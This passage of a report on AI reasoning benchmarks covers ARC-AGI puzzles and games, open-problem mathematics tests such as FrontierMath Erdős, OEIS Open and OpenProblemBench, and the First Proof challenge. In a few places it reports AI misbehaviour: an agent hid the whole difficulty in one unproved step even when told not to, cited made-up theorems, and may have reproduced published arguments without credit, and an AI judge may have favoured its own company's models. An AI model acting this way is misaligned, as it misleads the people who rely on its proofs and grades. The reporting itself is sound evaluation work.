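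The comparison with people is less certain than it looks in the table. About 19% of people's correct answers came with a rule that was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those answers had relied on shortcuts, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the real difference may be somewhat smaller than 27% against 7%. People also saw the puzzles as pictures, and the researchers didn't test whether people given digits would find the same shortcuts.

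A model's stated rule might also differ from how it solved the puzzle, but the team found that the rule matched the model's grid in over 90% of cases. But when the researchers ran 48 of the items three times, a model's rule fell into the same category each time in only about 55% of cases. The percentages therefore describe a general tendency of these models, and a model that used a shortcut once may not use it again on the same puzzle.

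With images, by contrast, the scores understated how well the models had grasped the concepts. Using Python, o3 solved only 29.2% of the items but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. It often got the size of the grid wrong or put an object slightly out of place.

These models are now old. A follow-up, *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), used newer models with open weights, which anyone can download. It also introduced 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts, made by a program that combines a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action. Each puzzle has ten test grids, because a rule that depends on an accident of colour or position is less likely to work on all ten.

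The best model solved 63.5% of the test grids on average, but every model solved all ten grids for fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If models understood each puzzle either completely or not at all, these two figures would be about the same. The gap means models often solved some of a puzzle's grids and failed on others. Shortcuts would explain this, but so would careless mistakes in writing out a grid, since one wrong square makes the whole answer wrong.

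Mondorf and colleagues also examined how the models represent puzzles internally. They found clusters of puzzles that involve recolouring, removing or moving objects, even when the specific rules were quite different. The models did not mainly group puzzles by concepts such as inside and outside. So they seem to form general categories, but not the ones the puzzles' designers intended.

A puzzle score is supposed to predict performance on puzzles that look different, where a shortcut is likely to fail. The model's method therefore matters, though it may not to someone who only needs the answer, and Beger and colleagues don't call the unintended rules incorrect. ARC-AGI-3 gives some protection against shortcuts, because a player with the wrong idea may clear the first level but will earn little credit for it.

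### New puzzles in a familiar format

ARC puzzles have been public since 2019, and developers have had good reason to train on them. In its analysis of the 2025 competition, the ARC Prize foundation reports that it gave Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of digits, with a prompt that mentioned neither ARC nor colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those digits. The foundation concluded that the model's training data must contain a lot of ARC material.

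A held-out set does little to prevent this kind of familiarity. A model that has practised on many public puzzles and imitations of them has learned which kinds of rules the designers like and how the examples usually reveal them. A private puzzle in the same style tests much the same skills, so although it counts as a novel problem, it is far less new to the model than to someone seeing ARC for the first time.

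The foundation couldn't tell whether the laboratories had done this deliberately, or how much it had raised their scores. It also saw real progress in the results, since a reasoning system can apply what it learned from broad practice to puzzles that differ from those it trained on.

Beger and colleagues made a preliminary measurement of the effect. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the public evaluation puzzles in their original form and with every digit replaced by a symbol, such as 3 with @. This does not change a puzzle's logic. Averaged over two runs, the model's score fell from 79% with digits to 65% with symbols on ARC-AGI-1, and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2.

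This suggests that familiarity with the digits accounts for some of the score but not most of it. Symbols may be harder for a language model to process for reasons unrelated to ARC, which would exaggerate the effect. But the model could still recognise the typical rules after the digits are swapped, so the total benefit from practice might be larger than the drop.

Practice on the public games should help less with ARC-AGI-3, but developers can still study those games and build many more in the same format. Repeating the symbol experiment on the games, or changing how the games present the grid, would be an easy way to test whether newer models depend on the format.

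### Closed games and open-ended problems

A model that wins these games without shortcuts or much relevant practice will still have shown its ability only in a very restricted world. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman suggested that people might later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. ARC Prize called the model's results a major milestone but didn't accept that conclusion. It had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this in its report on Astra.

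The foundation gives two main reasons: the games are deterministic, and their mechanics and goals are closed-ended. In a deterministic game, the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, so a player can often settle a question with one experiment. A biologist who repeats an experiment gets slightly different results each time and has to decide whether a difference is real. A closed-ended game has a goal that somebody has already reached, and the software detects when the player reaches it. Researchers often don't know whether their problem has a solution, and they may have to decide what would count as one.

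When Astra launched, its score on ARC-AGI-3 was eight times Sol's with the same harness, but both models scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. According to TNW, Astra was better than Sol at long knowledge-work tasks and made up fewer facts, but it was worse at banking support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long texts. The equal index scores don't cast doubt on Astra's improvement in the games, because the index isn't designed to measure how models handle new problems. They are evidence against using ARC-AGI-3 to predict how well a model will do at work in general.

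Using real facts can make a test less artificial. In *CRESOWLVE*, Ismayilzada, Cuomao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from *What? Where? When?*, a Russian quiz show that began in the 1970s. Teams of six expert players get 60 seconds to answer each question, often by connecting facts from different fields. The researchers collected 3,789 questions from a public archive, removed those that depended on an object or picture in the studio or on detailed knowledge of Russian language and culture, and translated the rest into English. They classified 352 of the remaining 2,413 questions as factual and 2,061 as creative, and used only the creative ones in the benchmark.

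The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 76% of the English questions correctly, as judged by another AI model. No model without a reasoning stage reached 30%. Reasoning more than doubled GPT-5.4's score, from 21% with reasoning off to 53% at its medium setting.

The factual questions serve as a control. Every model did worse on the creative ones, and in English the gap ranged from 6 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 17 for Mistral Large 3. The researchers balanced the two groups' difficulty ratings before comparing them. The number of facts or fields a question involved didn't predict how hard it was. In most of the best models, the most common mistakes were missing the connection between facts and choosing the wrong detail from a correctly identified source, while inventing facts was rarer. This supports the researchers' view that the hard part is connecting the facts, although an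 AI model did most of the sorting of both questions and errors.

The benchmark's realism comes with a greater risk of contamination, because the questions and answers have been on a public website. The strongest commercial models did better in the original Russian than in English. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86% in Russian, and the researchers found evidence that memorisation had helped it there. They didn't test people on the questions. They point out that an expert team answered every question correctly at least once, but like ARC Prize's 100% for humans, this doesn't show how a typical player would do. Each question also has an answer that its writer knows, so CresOWLve is closer to the real world than ARC-AGI in its content but not in its form.

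### Why GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 scored below 1%

GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. To find out why, ARC Prize studied 160 replays and records of the models' reasoning for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Its staff wrote a winning strategy for each public game, used AI coding agents to compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, and checked the findings by hand. They found three common patterns of failure.

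Most often, a model noticed what a move did but didn't work out what that meant for the game as a whole. In the game cd82, the player must turn a container the right way and then dip it in paint to reproduce a target pattern. Opus had recognised by its fourth move that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth it had seen another key apply the paint. It never combined the two observations into a plan and scored 0%.

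The models also mistook the games for others in their training data. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about key combinations, as if it were Breakout, the arcade game in which a ball knocks out bricks. It wasted moves testing that idea and also scored 0%. A superficial resemblance led the model to a wrong theory of the whole game, though knowledge of other games could in principle have helped.

Sometimes a model won a level with a wrong theory of how the game worked. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 moves while working from the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter. The second level required the player to match shapes and push things, but Opus kept clicking on the targets to try to fill them. It never recovered and scored 2.04%. This is much like the shortcuts in ConceptARC, except that the next level exposed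 the mistake.

The two models tended to go wrong in different ways. Opus settled on a theory quickly and stuck to it even when it was false. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including correct ones, but didn't commit to any of them. In ar25, it recognised that the game involved reflection, then compared it with Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi.

ARC Prize attributed these failures to the models' difficulty in forming and revising theories. Prompted by this analysis, OpenAI examined Sol's attempts and concluded that much of the confusion came from the harness. OpenAI's explanation fits GPT-5.5's behaviour well, since a model that loses its reasoning after every move is likely to keep reopening questions it has already considered. It may also explain some failures to turn observations into a plan. It works less well for Opus in ka59, where the model carried a false theory from one level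 to the next and better memory might only have preserved the mistake.

The evidence about GPT-5.5 is also weaker than the evidence about Opus. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the standard test, so the foundation ran it again in a mode that prompted it to describe its thinking more explicitly. Its official score comes from the standard test, where it may have made different mistakes than in the second run.

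The later results suggest that both the interface and the models' reasoning contributed to the low scores. Preserving Sol's reasoning and summarising its history nearly tripled its score, but left it 10 points below OpenAI's estimate for the average person. Astra then scored far higher than Sol with the Standard harness, so a better model could overcome much of the handicap. To separate the two causes for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the foundation would have to rerun both models with their reasoning preserved and see which of the three failures remained.

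## Open problems fixed in advance and tried on a set budget

A perfect score on the ARC-AGI games would not show that a model can solve a problem nobody has solved before, because the games' designers know how to win. Laboratories' discoveries do concern unsolved problems, but the announcements usually leave out the failures. Since late 2025, several research groups have tried to combine the advantages of both by choosing a list of unsolved problems in advance, running a system on every one, and reporting all the results. In the strictest versions, every system also gets the same budget and works without human help.

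Choosing open problems in advance and trying them on a set budget resolves most of Tao's complaints about reports of AI discoveries. The number of problems chosen gives the denominator for the success rate, and the budget shows how much effort went into each attempt. A model also has no solution to copy if the problem really is open, but that is hard to establish.

### How FrontierMath Erdős works

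The strictest of these tests is FrontierMath Erdős, Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark of 68 conjectures. Bloom picked them from the 652 problems that his website listed as open, including only those whose proof or disproof would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human had found it. He set no target for the number of problems and no upper limit on their difficulty.

By August, AI's greatest mathematical successes had come from Erdős's problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). But Bloom had criticised people for using his website to measure AI progress. Its problems vary hugely in difficulty and in how hard anyone had tried to solve them, and many that AI solved were obscure and could be solved with small changes to well-known techniques. He makes an exception for a few famous problems, including unit distance. With his list,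 he tries to name in advance the open problems whose solutions would matter as much.

Some of the 68 conjectures are easy to state. One is that for every whole number n above 2, the fraction 4/n is the sum of three different fractions with 1 on top. Three others concern how many colours it takes to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark has a conjecture for each. Another problem has two conjectures, so the 68 conjectures cover 65 problems.

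Volunteers and staff had already written 50 of the statements in Lean for the *Formal Conjectures* library. An AI system translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* says that Epoch AI's staff are not Lean experts, that some of these translations may contain errors, and that Epoch AI is looking for more experts to check them.

Each model works alone on a computer with Lean, Python and algebra software but no internet access. It can search an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, keep notes, and delegate work to copies of itself. It continues until it has proved or disproved the conjecture, spent $300, or worked for 72 hours. The program Comparator then checks any proof.

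### The two solutions and a pricing mistake

Adamczewski and Bloom tested three OpenAI models (Astra, Sol and GPT-5.5) and two Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1). Only Astra resolved any conjectures. It disproved conjecture 74 in 15 hours for $218 and proved conjecture 126 in 16 hours for $247.

Conjecture 74 is about colouring networks so that no two linked points share a colour. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that some infinite networks need infinitely many colours even though every finite piece of them needs only two once a few links are removed. Astra showed that if the number of links to remove grows slowly enough with the size of the piece, three colours are always enough. Conjecture 126 is about how many prime numbers divide at least one of the sums formed by adding n different whole numbers in pairs. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved that this count grows at least as fast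 as the logarithm of n. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as the square root of n, which is much more than the conjecture asked for.

OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices at the time, so the harness calculated the model's costs at Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the cost of every attempt and counted only the resolutions that cost no more than $300 at the true prices. This removed a disproof of conjecture 1 that had cost $405, and lowered the score from 3 of 68 to 2 of 68.

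They point out a flaw in the correction. Astra could see its remaining budget, but the display used the wrong prices. When Astra had spent $300, the display showed only about $160 spent, and Astra might have worked differently had it known the true figure. The error probably made little difference to the final score, because Astra solved conjectures 74 and 126 again in every later attempt, always for less than $300.

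### What 0 of 68 and 2 of 68 can show

A model that scores 0 out of 68 may still have some chance of solving such problems. If it has the same chance p of resolving each conjecture, and the attempts are independent, it fails on all 68 with probability (1 − p)^68. This is about 50% when p is 1% and 5% when p is about 4.3%. By the usual 5% standard, a score of zero is therefore compatible with any true rate up to about 4%.

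Astra's 2 successes in 68, about 3%, are compatible with true success rates from roughly 0.4% to 10%. A model with a true rate below that range would get two or more successes less than once in forty runs, and a model with a rate above it would get two or fewer equally rarely. This range overlaps with the range for the models that scored zero. A model with a true rate of exactly 2 in 68 would score zero about 13% of the time.

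But the 68 conjectures are clearly not equally hard. Later attempts show that Astra reliably resolves conjectures 74 and 126 within $300, while each time it resolved one of three others, the cost was higher. Another run under the same rules would therefore probably produce 2 of 68 again. The wide range comes mainly from the choice of conjectures, since a different list of 68 that was just as famous and hard might include none that Astra can solve or as many as seven.

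The zeros for the other four models are less certain, because each had only one attempt at each conjecture. A model that could solve conjectures 74 and 126 half the time would fail at both in a quarter of runs. Running Sol and Fable several times on just these two conjectures would take little compute and would help show whether Astra can do something they can't.

### Repeated attempts and the cost of failure

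In the less systematic attempts that followed, Adamczewski and Bloom sometimes changed the harness as well as the budget, and they didn't try every conjecture equally often. These are the five conjectures that Astra resolved at least once, counting the benchmark run:

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
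| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Conjecture 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two groups have the same sum. The first n powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) have this property, and the largest is 2^(n−1). Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra showed that for large n it can be smaller than any chosen fraction of 2^n.

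All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five conjectures. The 14 successful attempts cost only about $4,600, roughly 2% of the total. A laboratory that made the same attempts but published only the solutions could truthfully report an average of about $330 per solution. OpenAI's cost figure for its ten August results leaves out the failures in the same way. For the benchmark run alone, Adamczewski and Bloom estimate about $10,000 per resolution, since each attempt may cost $300 and about 3% succeed.

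Astra never resolved 63 of the conjectures. It made two to five complete attempts at 56 of these, and all 172 attempts failed, so its average chance of success on them is probably below 2% per attempt. Astra can solve two conjectures on the list whenever it tries and three others some of the time, but it rarely or never solves the rest. If OpenAI's 4,000 problems follow a similar pattern, rerunning the same model on the failures would add few new results.

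The repeated successes also offer a weak check on contamination, because a model reproducing a forgotten paper would be more likely to give the same argument each time. On first inspection, the six disproofs of conjecture 74 contain three different arguments, as do the four proofs of conjecture 126. The two disproofs of conjecture 1, however, are essentially the same.

### Longer lists of easier problems

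Google DeepMind had already tried a longer list in the spring, when it tested an AI agent named AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 Erdős statements then available in the *Formal Conjectures* library (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*). Several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro write partial proofs in Lean and revise them when Lean reports an error. A cheaper model ranks the partial proofs, and the system builds on the most promising ones. The system can also pass smaller steps to AlphaProof, a specialised prover.

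The agent proved or disproved 9 of the 353 statements, or 2.5%. That is close to Astra's 3%, but the lists are very different. Volunteers chose which problems to translate into Lean, and the 353 statements include separate parts of single problems and variants of differing strength. The nine statements come from seven problems, only four of which Adamczewski and Bloom consider unambiguously resolved. Of the other three, the resolution of one depends on how the word "density" is read, another has a part that remains open, and the agent proved only a variant of the third. Dividing 4 by 353 wouldn't give a proper rate either, because it would divide a count of problems by a count of statements.

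Tsoukalas and colleagues give the cost as a few hundred dollars per solved problem, but they warn that this leaves out the cost of searching for proofs of all the statements the agent failed to solve. They also examined a random sample of failures. The agent often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved step that restated the problem in slightly different words, even when the prompt told it not to. In other cases, it relied on made-up theorems that it claimed were in the literature. Lean rejected both kinds of proof as incomplete.

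Afterwards, the researchers gave the nine solved statements to a much simpler agent, which only alternates between Gemini and Lean. It solved all nine, though at a higher cost on the hardest, so the full agent's extra components weren't necessary for these results. We don't know how the simple agent would have done on all 353, because the researchers ran it only on the statements the full agent had solved.

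The team also used the full agent on conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Gemini chose 500 of 2,649 open conjectures, looking for ones that were interesting but not famous and that suited automatic proof. It also translated them into Lean, and technical problems ruled out eight, leaving 492. To catch bad translations, the agent first had to prove that each formal definition gives the first few terms of the right sequence. The agent found proofs for 44 conjectures (9%), and people then checked these for faulty statements and earlier proofs.

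*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) turned these 492 conjectures into a benchmark that anyone can run with any model. With a simple harness and $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 (30%), GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. On a random subset of 100 conjectures, with $200 for each, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% and GPT-5.6 Sol 43%. Neither access to the mathematical literature nor a more elaborate harness made a difference.

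Fable 5, Sol and GPT-5.5 all scored 0% on FrontierMath Erdős, although the same models can solve nearly half of the OEIS conjectures with less money per problem. Most of the OEIS conjectures have probably had little attention. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them, and for 47% the sequence's OEIS entry cites no outside work.

Some of the 147 may also be easy because their formal statements are faulty. Adamczewski didn't recheck the translations, and a faulty statement is often easier to prove than the intended one. When he ran Claude's submissions through Comparator instead of the original checker, he got 144 successes. Comparator rejected solutions to five conjectures with defective formal statements and accepted two proofs that had exhausted the other checker's resources. Comparator doesn't detect well-formed statements that mean something other than the original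 conjecture.

The share of conjectures solved also rose with spending, by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase across the runs, and had not clearly leveled off at $200. The average solution cost between $6 and $10, depending on the model, but this again excludes money spent on conjectures the model failed to resolve. If Claude Opus 4.8 spent the full $50 on each of those, its total cost would be about $127 per solution, still far below the $10,000 for a resolution on FrontierMath Erdős.

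### Open problems that somebody had already solved

These comparisons assume that the problems on the lists are open. A Google DeepMind project tested that assumption on the Erdős problems, though this wasn't its main purpose. From 2 to 9 December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a research agent on all 700 problems that Bloom's website then marked as open. The agent wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language and checked them itself. Mathematicians then went through the answers that passed:

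| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems marked as open | 700 |
| Answers that passed the agent's own check | 212 |
| Answers that people could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Correct answers to the problem as written | 63 |
| Correct answers to the problem as intended | 13 |
| Solutions that appeared to be new | 5 |

Of the 63 correct answers, 50 solved a version of the problem that Erdős didn't intend. Often the agent had misinterpreted a technical term, or someone had left out a condition when copying the problem. In one case, Erdős had written the problem down incorrectly.

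The literature already contained solutions to eight of the remaining 13 problems. The agent found the published solutions to five of them. It solved the other three correctly, and people later found earlier solutions. Problem 397 was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese competition used to select students for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The answer to problem 1089 was in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question.

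Feng and colleagues found it harder to search for earlier solutions than to check the proofs. At one point they counted nine new solutions, but the number fell to five as they and outside experts searched further. They consider five an upper limit, and their experts think none of the five would justify a research paper on its own. A model may also have learned a published argument in training and reproduced it without saying so, which they call "subconscious plagiarism".

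The eight problems with known solutions make up only about 1% of the 700 problems but 62% of the meaningful successes. A list with very few already solved problems can therefore still produce many false discoveries, because those problems are much easier for a model than the others. The true number of already solved problems is probably higher, since the study found only those where the agent produced an answer.

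According to Feng and colleagues, the website's label "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and didn't find it. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 had helped locate published solutions to ten problems that the website hadn't marked as solved. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, warns against treating 13 of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include results from literature searches and nobody had independently checked that all 700 were open. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) says the Erdős problems that AI solved early this year are generally regarded as low-hanging fruit.

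Bloom's choice of 68 problems reduces this risk. Most have received much attention for decades, so specialists would probably know of any existing solution. But with a list of obscure problems, every success needs a thorough literature search, which takes longer than running the model.

### Checking answers without Lean

Many research problems are hard to write in Lean, and some benchmarks use other checks. Problems in HorizonMath and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* require a concrete object that is hard to find but easy for a computer to test, such as a formula or a graph with certain properties. HorizonMath contains 101 problems according to Adamczewski and Bloom, and 113 according to a later paper on another benchmark. *FrontierMath: Open Problems* now has 50 problems that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, and each problem has its own checking program.

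Such tests work for only a small part of mathematics, since most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement. An answer that passes may also remain unproven. HorizonMath can accept a formula because it matches a number to many decimal places, and it describes such formulas as "best regarded as conjectures until proven". It also needs an AI judge to reject answers that merely copy the number. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems because their checking programs might have missed correct solutions.

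Some problems may ask for an object that does not exist. Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of the 50 problems in *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, or 5 to 20, are unsolvable in the required form, so even a perfect system might score only 60%. The prove-or-disprove format avoids most of this problem, because a model can earn credit by showing that a conjecture is false. A conjecture could still be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms, though nobody knows whether any of the 68 is.

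AI judges can handle almost any kind of problem, but their verdicts are less reliable. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected 82 open problems from the research literature, 46 in mathematics and 36 in theoretical physics, ranging from Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 to questions from the past two years. Each of seven models had up to 12 hours per problem without internet access or a fixed budget. Four AI models then judged each answer separately, without reference solutions.

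Astra got the highest average, 14.0%, and no other model exceeded 7.0%. But the judges disagreed about how many problems Astra had solved. Sol counted 15, Kimi K3 counted 13, and GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max counted 9 each. All four judges also took the test. Sol gave the two OpenAI models, Astra and itself, higher marks than any other judge did, and gave the other five models the lowest marks of any judge. Sol may be better at spotting mistakes, or it may find arguments written in a style like its own more convincing. Mathematicians would have to check the answers to find out which.

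All four judges agreed on some cases. One problem concerns Linus Pauling's estimate of a system's leftover disorder at low temperature. It asks whether the estimate's error vanishes as each point in a network gains more neighbours, whatever the network's size. Other models proved special cases or left a step unproved. Astra gave a limit on the error that doesn't depend on the network's size, and every judge accepted its answer as a full solution.

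The judges also graded partial progress, which a Lean checker can't do. In 84% of their judgments of Astra's answers, they found either a full solution or a substantial advance. That seems high for problems that specialists have left open, and it rests entirely on the judges' opinions. Partial credit can still reveal differences that a count of full solutions misses. When Li and colleagues gave Qwen internet access, it still solved five problems, but the number with substantial partial progress rose from 59 to 68. Three of the five solutions were new, and it lost three earlier ones, so a single run gives only a rough idea of what a model can solve.

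This table compares the best result on each list for which there is a published score:

| List | Problems | Check | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | Lean | 3%, GPT-6 Astra at $300 each |
| Erdős statements tried by Tsoukalas and colleagues | 353 | Lean, with experts checking the statements | 2.5%, AlphaProof Nexus |
| Erdős problems tried by Feng and colleagues | 700 | Mathematicians, after an AI filter | 0.7% apparently new, Gemini agent |
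| OEIS Open | 492 | Lean | 30%, Claude Opus 4.8 at $50 each |
| OEIS Open, random subset | 100 | Lean | 44%, Claude Fable 5 at $200 each |
| OpenProblemBench | 82 | Four AI judges | 14.0%, GPT-6 Astra |

Differences in scores between rows mostly reflect how the lists were made and how strict the checks are. Comparing models makes sense only within a row, and only when they had the same budget.

### Formal proofs and personal choices

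A Lean benchmark also tests how well a model can write Lean. A model may find a correct argument and still fail because the argument uses a standard theorem missing from Mathlib, which the model would have to prove first. For example, FrontierMath Erdős would reject the Lean version of the unit distance disproof because that version assumes two earlier theorems without proving them. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability for this reason.

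Bloom's list is also, by his own account, personal and subjective, and it favours subjects that he and Erdős both liked. Seven of the 68 problems are about Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum. One new idea might resolve several of these problems, though Bloom would be surprised if it resolved all seven. Proving one of the three conjectures about colouring the plane would disprove the other two. That single result would add more than four percentage points to a model's score, which is more than Astra has earned in total.

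The benchmark also gives no credit for finding a good question or for showing that a conjecture implies a famous unsolved one, though mathematicians often value both highly. Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, says that in his own work, finding the statement of an important intermediate result is often much harder than proving it.

### How a list wears out

Every solution makes the list less useful. By about the end of October 2026, Epoch AI had recorded solutions to 17 of the benchmark's original 68 problems, found with or without AI. This doesn't mean that any model would now score 25%, because the count includes solutions found with any budget and any amount of human help, and leaves out failed attempts.

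Once a solution is public, future models may learn it in training, and the problem then tests memory instead of discovery. None of the models Epoch AI had evaluated by 29 October had this advantage, because their training data ended in June 2026 or earlier, before the first solutions appeared. For newer models, Adamczewski and Bloom propose leaving out the conjectures that people or AI systems had resolved before the model's training data ended, and comparing all models on the rest.

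Removing the solved problems keeps the comparison fair but makes it much less informative. If the 17 solved problems correspond to 17 conjectures, 51 remain, and a score of 0 of 51 is compatible with a true success rate of up to almost 6%. The remaining conjectures are also harder on average, because the easier ones were solved first. Astra would score zero on them because both of its successes are among those removed, as would any model whose successes had all become public. A new model could therefore look better than Astra by solving a single conjecture, even if it would have done worse on the original list.

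The obvious remedy is to add new problems. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) collects 12,151 records of open problems from 62 sources in ten fields and includes a benchmark of 200 mathematics problems in Lean. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for AI agents built from open problems in science. But someone has to check that each new problem is still open and that its formal statement is right, and the new problems may be easier or harder than the ones they replace. To compare scores from different years, a benchmark's makers would have to run some of the same models on both the old and new lists before the old solutions reach the training data.

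## Problems whose answers are known but unpublished

A problem that looks open may have a forgotten solution, or no solution in the form a test requires. An examiner can avoid both difficulties by choosing a recently solved problem whose solution has not been published. Because a solution exists, a failure counts against the system. As long as the solution stays secret, a model cannot have learned it in training and cannot look it up.

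An AI company may have access to answers that are unpublished. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *First Proof* that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, an earlier Epoch AI test with several hundred unpublished problems, and has access to some of the problems and their solutions. The eleven mathematicians wanted First Proof to be a test whose answers only they had.

### How First Proof kept its answers secret

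In February 2026, a group of mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten questions that had come up in their own research. Each had a proof of about five pages or less that had never appeared online or in a talk. They posted the proofs encrypted and made them readable on 13 February, about a week after publishing the questions. They had first tested roughly 20 candidate questions on commercial models with data sharing switched off. Google still kept the conversations for three days and OpenAI for 30, so the companies briefly held the questions but not the human proofs.

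The first round had no official grading, and anyone could take part however they liked. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company ran an internal model on all ten problems while the model was still in training. OpenAI considered at least five of its proofs likely to be correct, after withdrawing its claim about a sixth. But staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and for some problems they picked the best of several attempts, so the result doesn't show what the model could do alone. Daniel Litt, quoted in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, estimated that all the models together had solved "maybe eight" of the problems, but also produced thousands of pages of garbage.

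For the second round, the organisers ran every system themselves. Under the rules in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), contributors submitted problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. They agreed not to discuss the problems with AI systems except through a service that keeps no data, and not to work for AI companies from March to September. The project accepted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, but didn't use them to pay its editors or directors.

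In April, the contributors tried their problems on several public models, with a limit of 30 minutes. The models solved none of the ten that the organisers eventually used. The organisers had dropped two other candidates, one because it followed immediately from a published result and the other because a model's search found a paper that nearly settled it. Dropping them made the test a little harder than a random sample of such problems, but it also removed two that a system could have solved mostly by searching.

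Each system then received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return its proofs, with internet access but no human help. Only systems built on publicly available models could enter. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that this rule excluded Google's specialised mathematics system Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge mathematician who runs his own tests of AI, told him that he would have liked the laboratories' internal models to be included. The results therefore cover only the AI that mathematicians could use in May 2026, and the laboratories may have had much stronger systems.

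### Seventeen passes in 39 submissions

The organisers tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro by itself and three university harnesses. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, and a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) mainly used the same model. Momus, from Princeton, used Gemini 3.1 Pro. ProofCouncil returned nothing for problem 6 because of errors on OpenAI's side, which left 39 submissions.

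Thirty specialists graded the proofs, two or three to each. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names so the referees didn't know which system had written which proof. Referees could call a proof essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. Revisions counted as minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to make them without a further check. A proof passed if referees called it essentially flawless or asked only for minor revisions.

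ProofCouncil passed on six problems, UCLA and ChatGPT on five each, and Momus on one. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems:

| Problem | Contributors' account of the effort | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Quick for a good graduate student who knows an earlier proof, perhaps years otherwise | 3 of 4 |
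| 3. Discrete probability | No time given; depends on spotting one connection | 1 of 4 |
| 4. Metric geometry | Two weeks at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| 5. Stochastic equations | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6. Lattice theory | Four to five months, including work on a larger conjecture | 2 of 3 |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| 8. Matroids | No time given; within reach of an advanced graduate student | 0 of 4 |
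| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | No time given; depends on one trick | 3 of 4 |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Two or three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |

The time people needed to solve a problem was a poor predictor of whether the systems could solve it. UCLA's harness and ChatGPT both gave essentially flawless proofs for problem 6, the one that had taken its contributors longest. No system came close on problem 4. The contributors of problem 8 had estimated a 40–50% chance that an advanced AI system would write a correct verification, but all four systems failed.

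Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, suggested to Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from published work, either in their subject or in the ideas of the proof, and weren't necessarily harder. If she's right, the systems did worst on the most novel problems. Her impression is based on three problems, but the solutions to problem 2 support it.

Castelvecchi's headline that humans outperformed AI rests on a comparison with the same weakness as ARC Prize's 100% score for people. The organisers accepted only problems that humans had already solved, and nobody asked a mathematician to try all ten in 24 hours.

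### How referees judged new ideas

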